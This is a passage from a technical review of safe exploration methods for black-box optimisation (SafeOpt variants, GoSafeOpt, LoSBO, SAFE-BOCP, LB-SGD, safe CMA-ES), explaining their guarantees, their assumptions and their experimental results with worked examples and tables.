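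Information-theoretic safe exploration (ISE) needs neither a grid nor the Lipschitz constant L. Like modified SafeOpt, it uses only the model to certify inputs as safe. It then tests the certified input whose result should reveal the most about whether some other input is safe.

ISE measures this by entropy, which peaks at 1 bit when an input has a 50% chance of being safe. C has a 31% chance of being unsafe, which gives 0.89 bits, while B's 0.06% gives only 0.007 bits, so there is much more to learn about C's safety than B's. ISE can't test C, which isn't certified, so it looks for a certified input x whose value is related closely enough to C's to reduce that uncertainty. An optimiser varies x over the safe set and the second input (C in this example) over the whole region, and picks the pair with the largest expected reduction in entropy.

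On 100 random functions in two dimensions, ISE expanded the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt did with any tested value of L, and the two had similar rates of unsafe tests. In these experiments StageOpt also certified inputs from the model and used L only to help choose the expanders, but a badly chosen L still slowed it down. If L was too high, StageOpt ran out of expanders as it approached the threshold. If L was too low, almost every input counted as an expander, and StageOpt wasted tests deep inside the safe region.

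ISE also worked on a five-dimensional function. In nine and ten dimensions, the team restricted each choice to a random line through the region, because finding the best pair also becomes difficult.

The guarantee for ISE is weaker than SafeOpt's. The proof shows that, if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually becomes as small as desired, but not that the set will reach everything defined as reachable in SafeOpt's theorem.

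### Safe regions with a gap between them

None of these methods can be relied on to find a better safe region beyond an unsafe one. SafeOpt cannot do so if L is correct. If it certifies every point within 0.65 of A, all those points are safe, so the certified area cannot extend across an unsafe gap. GP-based certificates usually stop at a gap too, because uncertainty increases with distance from the tests.

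*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) proves that SafeOpt, however long it runs, can find the best safe input only if that input was already reachable from the original seeds. In the paper's example of a simulated robot arm, a grid search over two controller settings revealed a second safe region, separate from the one that contained the seeds, and SafeOpt never found it.

An engineer who knows a safe input in each region can supply both as seeds. Without that knowledge, a search has to either test an input it cannot certify or get evidence from another source.

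### Switching to a backup controller

On many machines, a bad controller does not do damage immediately. A robot arm heading for a wall takes some time to get there, and another controller may still be able to stop it. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this delay to test controllers that it cannot certify beforehand.

GoSafe has three stages. It first runs SafeOpt from the machine's normal starting state, meaning quantities such as its position and speed. Next, it learns in which other states each safe controller can take over and keep the machine safe. Finally, it tests controllers from outside the safe set while monitoring the state, and switches to a known safe controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. If a new controller completes its test without a switch, GoSafe has found a new safe input, possibly in a separate region, and returns to the first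 stage to explore around it.

The second stage uses a grid over both states and controllers, which is practical only for simple machines. GoSafeOpt, the successor from Sukhija and colleagues, avoids the grid by storing every state the machine passes through during a safe test. A controller that was safe from the start of a test would also be safe if it took over at any of those later states, because the machine would follow the rest of the same path.

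During a risky test, GoSafeOpt keeps the new controller running only while some stored pair of a controller a and a state s satisfies

l(a) ≥ Lₛ (distance from the current state to s + Ξ)

for every safety constraint. Here l(a) is the lower bound on the safety margin of controller a, Lₛ limits how fast that margin can change with the state, and Ξ (xi) is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. Suppose that only the arm's position matters, a stored controller keeps at least 10 cm from the wall, Lₛ = 1 and the arm moves at most 2 cm between measurements. The test can continue while the arm is within 8 cm of a position that the stored controller has passed through. If no stored pair meets the condition, GoSafeOpt switches to the one with the largest remaining margin.

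GoSafeOpt deliberately tests controllers that might drive the arm into the wall if they ran to the end, but it aims to ensure that the arm never hits the wall. Its guarantee requires frequent measurements of the state, a known limit on movement between measurements, and a machine that always behaves the same way in the same state. The constraint must also depend on the worst moment of the test, such as the smallest distance to a wall, rather than on a running total. The method would not work for a single drug dose whose effects doctors cannot reverse.

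In the simulation with two safe regions, Sukhija and colleagues ran each method 20 times with 200 tests per run. SafeOpt barely improved on its starting controllers, while GoSafeOpt found the second region and came within 0.007 of the best score from the grid search. All of SafeOpt's tests were safe, as were 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's. GoSafeOpt's failures happened during its SafeOpt-style stage, not during the risky tests with a backup.

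In a second simulation, the search tuned four settings for an arm that had to follow a path. GoSafeOpt performed about as well as constrained EI but made no unsafe tests, whereas constrained EI averaged more than 15 per run. The team also tuned three settings on a real arm next to a wall, in three runs of 50 tests each. There were no collisions, and the final controller followed the path more accurately than the manufacturer's settings did. The team had chosen the model settings for the real arm using a simulator, which many machines do not have.

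### Borrowing evidence from another machine

An optimiser can also use data from a similar machine to find separate safe regions. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) applies this idea to mobile-network antennas, where trying one new setting may take up to a day. Its algorithm, CoSBO, tunes settings such as antenna tilt to improve service, while requiring that enough users still receive an acceptable signal.

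CoSBO begins with one setting of the new antenna that engineers know to be safe. It then looks for the most similar antenna in the network by comparing how the antennas responded to changes in another setting, such as beam width, because there are no results yet for the new antenna's tilt. By default, it copies ten data points on tilt from the best match into the new antenna's model and then runs SafeOpt-MC.

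In one simulated example, the borrowed data produced three separate safe regions before the search had explored the gaps between them. In the simulations, the method also needed fewer tests than SafeOpt-MC in the early stages.

Castell Blasco and Bouton warn that a poorly matched antenna may reduce the benefit. It could also reduce safety, because the model uses the borrowed values as evidence about the new antenna. If the two antennas respond differently to tilt, CoSBO may certify a setting that leaves too many users without an acceptable signal.

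## When the confidence bounds are wrong

A search can certify an unsafe setting if its kernel has the wrong length-scale, its β is too small, or its data come from a poorly matched antenna. SafeOpt-type methods have no check beyond the lower bound on g, so if the true value lies below that bound, an unsafe input can enter the safe set. SafeOpt may test that input early, because it prefers certified inputs with wide intervals, which tend to lie far from earlier tests.

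The search is therefore only as safe as its intervals, however cautious the rule looks.

### What β has to cover

Like the proof for UCB, SafeOpt's guarantee needs a β large enough for the intervals to hold throughout the search with high probability. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula that analyses of these methods use most often, which Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017:

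β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

SafeOpt's theorem measures the function's roughness by its RKHS norm, and B is an upper limit on that norm. The norm depends on the kernel and rises with the function's height and steepness. With the kernel exp(−d²/2), a function that equals 1 at two inputs half a length-scale apart has a norm of at least 1.03, while one that drops from 1 to −1 over the same distance has a norm of at least 4.1.

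The second term covers the noise. Large measurement errors must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The information gain γ is the most that the tests so far could have revealed about the function, so it grows during the search, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Without noise, R is zero and only B remains.

Since γ is hard to calculate, Fiedler and colleagues use a version that depends on the inputs actually tested:

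β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here K is again the table of kernel values between the tested inputs, and λ is the noise variance that the GP assumes. In their main experiments, B was 10, while R, λ and δ were all 0.01. With a prior variance of 1, β is then 10.4 after one test and at most 11.0 after twenty, so almost all of β comes from the norm bound B.

For measurements without noise, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives a tighter limit. The true function can differ from μ(x) by at most σ(x) √(B² − M²), where M is the norm of the predicted mean.

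This limit shows what a given β assumes in the earlier one-point example, where a noise-free measurement of 1 leaves a predicted mean with a norm of 1. An interval of two standard deviations is certain to contain the true function only if B² − 1 is at most 4, which means a norm of at most 2.2. With h = −0.5, the model certifies a distance d, in length-scales, if

exp(−d²/2) − β √(1 − exp(−d²)) ≥ −0.5

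If we write k for exp(−d²/2) and square both sides, the limiting case becomes (1 + β²)k² + k + 0.25 − β² = 0. With β = 2, the positive root is k = 0.772, which gives d = 0.72, the distance stated in the previous section.

| β | Certified distance, in length-scales | Largest norm that β covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 10.0 |

If the true norm is 10, an engineer who sets β = 2 certifies almost five times the distance that the theory supports.

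### The multipliers that engineers use

Most applications fix β at 2 or 3. According to Stenger and colleagues, this often invalidates the guarantee, although the search may still behave cautiously in practice. Fiedler and colleagues list a β of 2 for the drone study, 3 for GoSafe and 4 for GoSafeOpt. They knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt with a theoretically valid β, and they put this down to the older formulas, which often give intervals too wide for the search to explore at all.

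Even if the GP's prior is exactly right, β = 2 leaves a 2.3% chance that an input at the very edge of the safe set is unsafe. Suppose that a search makes 50 tests, each exactly at the edge, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe evaluation is then

1 − 0.977⁵⁰ ≈ 68%

With β = 3 it would be 6.5%. A real search would usually do better, because many of its tests lie well inside the safe set and neighbouring tests share much of their error.

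One remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the tests, as Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*. A total risk of 1% over 50 tests allows 0.02% for each, which requires a β of about 3.5.

That is enough if the unknown function behaves like a random draw from the GP. SafeOpt's theorem instead treats the function as fixed, so only the noise is random. A bound that holds 97.7% of the time at an input chosen in advance may then fail more often at the inputs the search chooses, because those choices depend on the same noisy data. A reading that is too high because of noise raises the lower bounds around it, which can bring unsafe inputs into the safe set. The theorem therefore needs a bound that holds for all inputs and all steps at once.

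### How often the usual multiplier fails

Fiedler and colleagues first checked the intervals without running a search. They generated 100 random functions of one input, each with a norm of 10, and 10,000 noisy data sets for each function. They fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the interval with β = 2 contained the whole function. The interval failed on an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, so the interval must have failed on most data sets for some functions and rarely for many others.

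A failed interval causes an unsafe evaluation only if the search tests an input where the interval is wrong. The team therefore also ran 10,000 complete searches on each of 100 functions, with 20 tests per search. Part of every search region was unsafe. They compared ordinary SafeOpt with Real-β-SafeOpt, which calculates β from the second formula, and with their own method, LoSBO, which does not use β for safety.

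| Method | Runs with a safety violation | The same for the worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

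Final performance is 0% if the recommended input is only just safe and 100% if it is the best input in the region.

An engineer tuning one machine has only one function to optimise, so the column for the worst function matters more than the average. With β = 2, SafeOpt violated the constraint in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on that function. With the norm set to a quarter of its true value, it still failed 1,338 times, although the permitted failure rate was 1%.

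The correct norm prevented every violation but left 30% of the searches unable to start. Doubling the norm as a precaution raised this share to 68%. With wide intervals, the model may be unable to certify anything beyond the starting inputs. Fiedler and colleagues add that engineers cannot judge what norm would be conservative for a particular machine.

### When the kernel is wrong

The formulas for β also assume that the kernel suits the function. With a length-scale twice too long, the one-point model certifies inputs up to a distance of 1.44. At that distance, a GP with the correct length-scale would predict a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.93, which gives an 18% chance of an unsafe evaluation, while the engineer would believe the chance was 2.3%.

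Fiedler and colleagues ran Real-β-SafeOpt with a length-scale four times too long and the correct norm for the original kernel. Roughly one run in ten violated the constraint. The exact rate is unclear because the paper gives 12.57% for all runs but 9.43% (943 in 10,000) for the worst function, and the overall rate cannot be higher than the worst function's. A length-scale five times too short reduced performance instead. A smoother type of kernel than the correct one, with the right length-scale, made little difference to performance.

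Wrong GP settings have also caused safety violations in applications, according to a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, cited by Stenger and colleagues. Many safe BO studies therefore fix the kernel settings before the search, often with a short length-scale, but the engineer still has to choose them for a function that nobody has measured.

A model can predict well on average and still have intervals that are too narrow. Tonini and colleagues fitted several kernels to a simple simulated system whose unknown part was quadratic. Kernels from the squared-exponential family explained about 91% of the variance, yet their nominal 95% intervals contained only about 34% of the true values. If the errors were normally distributed, σ would have been about 4.5 times too small. A rougher Matérn kernel made less accurate predictions, but its intervals contained 74.5% of the values.

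One remedy is to hold out some data and enlarge σ until the intervals contain at least 95% of it. In safe BO, the held-out data would also have to come from safe tests, so it might not show how wrong the model is outside the safe set.

The function may well be roughest at the edge of stability. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from the target by a constant *a* at every step. After 100,000 steps, *a* = 0.9999 shrinks the distance to 0.005% of its starting value, while *a* = 1.0001 multiplies it by about 22,000. A length-scale that fits the stable settings could be far too long at the edge.

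### LoSBO: certifying from the slope

Real-β-SafeOpt was safe when given the correct norm, but engineers don't know the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical expressions for it and found none that would let engineers calculate it from what they could realistically know. Their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), needs only the Lipschitz constant L and an upper limit E on the size of the measurement noise.

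SafeOpt applies L to the GP's lower bound, whereas LoSBO applies it to the measurement itself. After measuring y at x, it certifies every input x′ that satisfies

y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, and the true value at x′ can be lower than that at x by at most L times the distance between the two points. If L and E are correct and the seeds are safe, every test is therefore safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

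The drill from the previous section has a true safety value of 0.8 at the seed speed, with h = −0.5 and L = 2. If the noise never exceeds 0.1, the reading is between 0.7 and 0.9, and LoSBO certifies between 0.55 and 0.65 units of extra speed. A reading of 0.9 certifies 0.65 units, the same as a noise-free measurement would.

The GP still determines which certified input to test next, so a bad kernel or a small β can waste tests but cannot make them unsafe. Engineers can adjust β during the search. Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO with β = 2, the same value that caused violations in SafeOpt. They suggest that the narrow intervals helped LoSBO find better inputs than Real-β-SafeOpt by allowing more optimistic exploration.

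They also set E to twice the true noise limit, to prevent false alarms. With E equal to the limit, LoSBO may test an input whose true value is just above h, and noise can push the reading below h. An operator might then stop the machine although nothing unsafe has happened. Doubling E keeps the true value at every newly certified input at least one noise limit above h, so the reading cannot fall below h.

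For safety, LoSBO thus relies on limits on the slope (L) and the noise instead of on the norm and the kernel. These limits are easier to interpret. A later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Stenger and colleagues also recommend simulation or a sensitivity analysis, but warn that finding a valid L is not trivial. Some evolutionary methods estimate L during the search, but the tests used for the first estimate have to be safe without it.

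Fiedler and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by calculating L from the test functions and adding 10%, which an engineer with an unknown function cannot do. Their results show that LoSBO works well with a good L, but they don't show that engineers can find one. The noise limit can also be a problem, because normally distributed noise has no maximum.

The proof that SafeOpt will reach the best reachable input does not carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some unusual cases, although they saw none in their experiments.

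A variant called LoS-GP-UCB also removes the grid. LoSBO's safe set consists of a ball around each tested input that had enough margin, plus any other seeds, so the variant searches each ball for the highest UCB score and tests the best point overall. On functions of one input, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The experiments also included functions with up to ten inputs.

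### Estimating the norm from data

Some researchers keep the norm in the formula and try to estimate it, but a finite number of tests gives only a lower limit on it. In the one-point example, the smallest-norm function that fits the measurement has a norm of 1, but the true function could have any larger norm. An engineer who used the norm of the fitted mean would therefore tend to choose a β that is too small.

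Wenzel and colleagues make the tests denser and denser and record the norm of the fitted function each time. This norm rises towards the true one. They fit a curve to its square,

M² = c − a qᵇ

where q is the largest distance from any input to its nearest test, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. As q shrinks to zero, the curve approaches c, so √c is their estimate of the true norm. A second algorithm estimates an upper limit instead.

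Their theory requires noise-free measurements, a suitable kernel such as a Matérn kernel, and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. An engineer must also be able to evaluate the function safely, which may be possible when it is a computer calculation. On a drone, the flights needed to estimate the norm would themselves need a safety certificate. Wenzel and colleagues say that learning-based control still has no general solution to the problem.

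Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm during the search, from the same few noisy tests. At each step, their algorithm does the following.

1. Generate 1,000 random functions that agree with the results so far, allowing for noise, but vary elsewhere.
2. Calculate the norm of each function.
3. Discard a fixed number of the largest norms, and use the largest remaining one as B.
4. Calculate β from B, then certify and choose inputs much as SafeOpt does.

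A neural network also sets a minimum value for B, but the guarantee does not rely on it. With the paper's settings, step 3 can discard just under 80 norms. By the theorem, there is then at least a 90% chance that B is large enough and, if it is, a 99% chance that the intervals hold. Together these give an 89% chance of a completely safe run. That figure holds only with 99% confidence, because the 1,000 functions are a random sample.

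On 200 artificial functions, the new algorithm underestimated the norm only twice. In a comparison on a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe evaluations when it assumed a norm of 1, and ran out of evaluations before finding the optimum when it assumed 25. The new algorithm found the optimum without any unsafe evaluations.

They also adapted trained controllers to six altered simulations, such as a lunar lander in wind. SafeOpt with a small norm often violated the constraint, sometimes by crashing the lander, while a large norm mostly made it overcautious or stopped it early. The new method improved all six controllers without an unsafe test, and did the same for the controller of a real balancing pendulum in 30 iterations.

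Part of this improvement comes from estimating separate norms for small regions around the tests. A function that is steep only in dangerous regions has a large norm overall but may have a small one near the safe tests, so the intervals there can be narrower. *PACSBO* (2024), an earlier method that estimates the norm from data, also uses local norms for this reason.

The guarantee replaces a known norm with the assumption that the real function's norm behaves like another random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the 1,000 generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to choosing a prior for a function that is fixed. The 200 artificial functions were also random combinations of kernel functions, so they fit this assumption better than a real machine might.

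### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* removes the norm from the calculation. The engineer chooses a set of basic shapes, called basis functions, and a probability distribution for the amount of each. The algorithm draws random combinations of these shapes and adjusts them to agree with the test results. At each input, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest value among the sampled functions.

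The number of samples determines how reliable the intervals are. Suppose the true function is another draw from the same distribution, and the engineer wants 99% confidence that it has at least a 90% chance of lying entirely inside the intervals. The basic theorem uses one upper and one lower bound at every grid point, which makes 20,000 bounds for one function on the drone's grid of 10,000 gain pairs. It would then require just over 200,000 sampled functions at each step. A second version of the theorem can give narrower intervals.

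This method can represent sudden jumps, which common GP kernels handle poorly. An engineer who expects the safety quantity to drop abruptly at some setting can include basis functions with jumps. The team tuned a real pendulum over 20 iterations without a violation.

This approach requires the engineer to supply a complete description of which functions are likely, instead of a smoothness limit. If that description includes no jumps and the real function has one, no number of samples will reveal it. The guarantee is also an average over the functions that the model can generate, whereas SafeOpt's theorem covers every function within its norm limit.

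### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop every assumption about the shape of the safety function but give up the goal of zero violations. Users of their method, SAFE-BOCP, choose a maximum violation rate α above zero, so α = 10% allows at most five unsafe evaluations in 50 tests.

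The method still builds its safe set from a GP, but it corrects the GP's intervals using online conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's intervals according to how reliable its past decisions were. Broadly, violations make the search more cautious, and a run of safe tests lets it take more risk.

Such a limit is possible without assumptions about g because the search begins with a known safe input. However badly the model performs, a search that has reached its limit of five violations can use that input for all its remaining tests. But α cannot be zero if the search is to learn anything. Without assumptions about g, a safe result at one input does not guarantee that any other input is safe, so the search can be certain of avoiding violations only if it never tests anything but the known safe input.

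Unlike the failure budget in Marco and colleagues' excursion search, SAFE-BOCP's limit holds even if the GP has the wrong kernel, a poor length-scale or a β that is much too small. A bad model can still make the search inefficient.

The strict form of the guarantee requires noise-free measurements of g, because noise can make an unsafe test look safe. A second version allows for noise by adding a safety margin, and guarantees only that the violation rate will stay within α with a chosen probability. It needs no assumption about the function, but requires a known limit on the probability of large upward measurement errors.

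Zhang and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants to limit how many of the molecules it tries cause side effects. Because the limit is on the number of failures, a mild side effect counts as much as a fatal one. With a single drone, even a limit of α = 2% over 50 flights would permit one crash.

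## Local search made safe without a global model

LoSBO uses measurements and a limit on the slope to certify inputs as safe, and uses its GP only to choose among them. A safe search may therefore not need a global model of uncertainty. Safe BO uses such a model both to certify inputs and to identify where more measurements would be informative. A local search moves in steps from points that have already worked, so it could check each step instead of certifying inputs with a global model, and could do without the model's guidance on where to measure.

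### Rejecting candidates next to a failure

Kaji, Ikeda and Kita (2009) proposed the simplest such check, violation avoidance, in *Avoidance of constraint violation for experiment-based evolutionary multi-objective optimization*. Before testing a new candidate, the evolutionary algorithm finds the nearest earlier test. If that test was unsafe, the algorithm discards the candidate and generates another.

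Engineers can make the rule stricter or looser by dividing each distance by a weight, with one weight for safe tests and another for unsafe ones. Suppose a search with one parameter has made a safe test at 0 and an unsafe test at 1. With equal weights, the rule accepts candidates between them up to 0.5. Doubling the weight of safe tests raises this limit to 0.67, and halving it instead lowers the limit to 0.33.

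Kim and colleagues list violation avoidance among the few methods that need no safe seed. It also needs no surrogate model or Lipschitz constant. But it cannot reject any candidate until after the first unsafe evaluation, because before then every candidate's nearest neighbour is safe.

The drill from earlier sections breaks its bit at speeds more than 1.3 units above the seed. After a safe test at the seed, violation avoidance would allow any speed. Suppose the search tries a speed 2 units above the seed and breaks a bit. The rule then allows only speeds less than 1 unit above the seed. If a test at 0.9 units succeeds, the limit rises to 1.45, which again allows speeds that break the bit. The rule uses only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so it ignores the strain measured at 0.9, which would have shown that little margin was left.

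### A barrier that grows near the limit

LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent) uses the measured margin. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the objective that becomes infinitely bad at the safety limit. For a search that maximises f, the new score is

f(x) + η log(g(x) − h)

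where η (eta) is a positive number that sets the strength of the barrier. If there are several constraints, each adds its own logarithm. The search moves in the direction in which this score rises fastest, which is

∇f(x) + η ∇g(x) / (g(x) − h)

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction and steepness of the fastest increase. The first term leads towards better performance and the second towards greater safety. Because the second term is divided by the remaining margin, it dominates near the limit.

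Suppose the drill's performance rises by 1 for each unit of speed, while its margin is 1.3 minus the speed. With η = 0.1, the slope of the score is 1 − 0.1/(1.3 − speed). The slope is positive below a speed of 1.2 and negative above it, so the search settles at 1.2, which is 0.1 short of the limit. With η = 0.01, it would settle 0.01 short. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues reduce η gradually, so the search approaches the limit in stages.

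The barrier keeps the search safe only if the steps are small. At a speed of 1.0 the score still has a slope of 0.67, and a step of half that size would raise the drill's speed to 1.33, where the bit breaks. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which builds on the same method, states that the steps must be small enough never to overrun the barrier's repulsion.

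### How long a step can be

LB-SGD limits each step to using at most half of the remaining margin, so some margin is left however many steps the search takes.

*Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) describes an earlier version of the method, which derived the limit on step length from the Lipschitz constant, L. A step no longer than the margin divided by 2L can use up at most half the margin. With a margin of 1.3 and L = 2, the drill's speed may rise by up to 0.325. If the engineer knew only that L was below 10, it could rise by up to 0.065.

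LB-SGD instead measures the current slope of g and uses a smoothness constant M, an upper limit on how fast that slope can change. The longest permitted step is

a / (2|s| + √(aM))

where a is the current margin and s is the slope of g in the direction of the step. If the drill's measured slope is −1 and M = 1, the speed may rise by 0.41. This rule allows longer steps where g is nearly flat, whereas the older one assumes the steepest possible slope everywhere. Usmanova and colleagues add that M is often easier to estimate than L.

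The safety guarantee has several conditions:

- The search starts at a known safe point with a known minimum margin.
- The engineer knows upper limits on the slopes of f and g and on how fast those slopes change.
- The noise averages zero, rarely produces large errors and has a known scale.

To prove that the search also converges, the team assumes that the search region is bounded and that, near the limit, some direction leads away from every constraint that is close to being broken. Two constraints facing each other across a narrow passage could violate the second assumption.

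On a machine that reports only values, the search has to estimate each gradient from extra tests near the current point. Usmanova and colleagues choose the test points at random on a small sphere around it, rather than from the more common normal distribution, which occasionally produces a point very far away that could be unsafe. The sphere's radius has to meet a condition like the one for steps, so that the extra tests are safe too.

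Noise is the method's main weakness. LB-SGD averages repeated measurements and subtracts an allowance for noise before it calculates the permitted step, but it also divides by the measured margin to find the direction. If a reading is wrong by up to 0.05, the calculated strength of the barrier's push is wrong by up to about 5% when the true margin is 1, but can be anywhere between two-thirds of its correct value and twice that value when the true margin is 0.1. The search therefore needs more measurements as it approaches the limit, which is often where the best settings are.

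### The price of safety

Usmanova and colleagues prove that LB-SGD needs at most on the order of d²/ε⁷ tests, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the target accuracy. They give γ(d)/ε² for SafeOpt, where γ(d) depends on the kernel and can grow exponentially with d.

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies LB-SGD's bound by four. Halving ε multiplies it by 128, compared with four for SafeOpt. LB-SGD therefore scales better than SafeOpt to many parameters but worse to high precision. ε also means something different in each bound. For SafeOpt, it is the shortfall from the best reachable input. For LB-SGD, it measures how close the search is to a point where no small safe move brings a clear improvement, which may be a minor local peak.

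If the problem has only one peak (a convex problem, in the paper's minimising form), LB-SGD reaches the best safe input, and its bound improves to d²/ε⁶. A method that knows the constraints beforehand needs about d²/ε³. Usmanova and colleagues call the extra factor of 1/ε³ the price of safety under unknown constraints. At ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

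This may overstate what safety has to cost, because nobody had proved that every safe method must pay that much. Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, have since reduced the price for problems with a single constraint. They replace the barrier with a simple penalty:

f(x) + λ(g(x) − h)

A large λ puts the highest-scoring point well inside the safe region. The algorithm then lowers λ in steps small enough that each new best point is no farther from the last than the margin divided by 2L. The penalty's gradient is not divided by the margin, so noise does not grow near the limit.

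For problems with one peak, and with noisy measurements of both values and gradients, the bound falls from 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1 this is a hundredfold reduction, so much of the original bound came from the barrier. With several constraints, the new method's bound grows by a factor of 1/ε, and it then has no advantage over LB-SGD on problems with many peaks.

### LB-SGD against safe Bayesian optimisation

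Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt and with LineBO, a safe BO method that searches along one line at a time. In the first task, f was a simple quadratic function and the best safe input lay on the safety limit. They ran the methods with two, three and four parameters and averaged the results over ten runs. For three and four parameters, they replaced SafeOpt with a faster version that searches with a swarm of points instead of a grid. With four parameters, LB-SGD already needed clearly fewer tests than either BO method.

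The second task used the Rosenbrock function, which has a long curved valley. With four parameters, LB-SGD did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO. In a third task, with 2, 10 and 20 parameters, the team compared LB-SGD only with LineBO. When the optimum lay on the safety limit, LineBO could get stuck at a poor point there, because few of its random lines led to inputs that were both safe and better. LineBO was still very efficient when the optimum lay well inside the safe region.

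The table gives the average computing time per run, in seconds.

| Task | Parameters | LB-SGD | LineBO | SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 0.8 | 40.8 | 212.5 |
| Rosenbrock | 2 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 27.0 |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 0.3 | 13.3 | 63.0 |
| Optimum on the limit | 10 | 2.2 | 298 | not run |
| Optimum on the limit | 20 | 2.7 | 1,038 | not run |

Computing time matters less on hardware, where a whole run of LineBO with 20 parameters would add about 17 minutes to tests that may take days. The number of tests matters more, but the evidence on it has a weakness, because the noise in the quadratic task had a standard deviation of only 0.001, which suits a noise-sensitive method like LB-SGD. LB-SGD also took only about half as many measurements per step as there were parameters, so one or two, whereas the theory requires a number that grows in proportion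 to 1/ε⁴.

Usmanova and Levy consider BO typically impractical above 15 parameters or 200 tests. That is too strict for ordinary BO, which Papenmeier and colleagues ran with up to 180 parameters and 1,000 tests. Kimiaei and Kungurtsev (2025) write in *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* that BO deteriorates rapidly once there are a few hundred variables. Usmanova and Levy's limit fits safe BO better, because safe BO must also work out which inputs are safe and which could expand the safe set.

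LB-SGD can handle far larger problems if gradients are available. In its largest test, it trained a neural network with about 588,400 parameters to steer simulated robots to a goal past obstacles. Each robot first trained on an easy version of the task with a large goal area, which gave LB-SGD a safe starting point, and then on a version with a smaller goal. All three types of robot soon broke the safety constraint after this change when trained with the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard alternative. They kept to it when trained with LB-SGD, but ended with slightly lower performance.

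Several of the theorem's conditions did not hold in this test, partly because the gradients came from a learned model of the robot's surroundings. The constraint also limited unsafe behaviour only on average across runs, so a robot could hit an obstacle occasionally and still count as safe. That would not be acceptable for a single drone.

### Safe balls for an evolutionary algorithm

Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024), in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, add a safety check to CMA-ES, which normally draws its candidates from a normal distribution without regard to danger. Their version, safe CMA-ES, surrounds each recent safe test x with a ball of radius

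δ(x) = min over j of (gⱼ(x) − hⱼ) / Lⱼ

where j runs over the safety constraints and Lⱼ is the estimated Lipschitz constant of the j-th. If a candidate falls outside all the balls, the algorithm moves it in a straight line towards the centre of the nearest one until it reaches the edge. It tests the candidate there.

Distances are measured in units of the current sampling distribution, so a ball is stretched in the directions in which CMA-ES takes long steps. This helps when g is much more sensitive to one parameter than to another, because a single Lipschitz constant in the original units would have to be large enough for the most sensitive parameter.

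Engineers do not supply L. The algorithm estimates it after each generation:

1. Fit a GP to the safety values from the last five generations.
2. Find the steepest slope of the predicted mean μ in the area around the current sampling distribution.
3. Increase this slope if there is little data or if recent tests were unsafe, and use the result as L.

None of this uses the GP's σ. With ten safe seeds, the correction for little data raises the estimate of L by 26%. The correction for unsafe tests is larger. If two of the eight candidates in a generation are unsafe, it raises L by 78%, which shrinks every ball to 56% of its former radius. The correction shrinks again after a generation without violations.

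As a precaution at the start, the algorithm also sets L to at least 100, begins at the best-scoring safe seed, and reduces the initial step size so that about 90% of candidates should fall inside the ball around that seed.

The method is weak where the slope changes, because μ reflects only the slopes in regions that have been tested. Suppose the drill's margin is 1.3 at the seed and falls by 1 per unit of speed at first, but by 3 per unit above a speed of 0.5. The bit then breaks at 0.77. If all the tests are at low speeds, the estimated slope is about 1 and the ball reaches to about 1.3, well past the breaking point. The large initial minimum for L helps only at the start, and the correction for unsafe tests comes after a bit has broken. The method also assumes noise-free measurements of g, so it makes no allowance for a reading that is too high.

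### How safe CMA-ES performed

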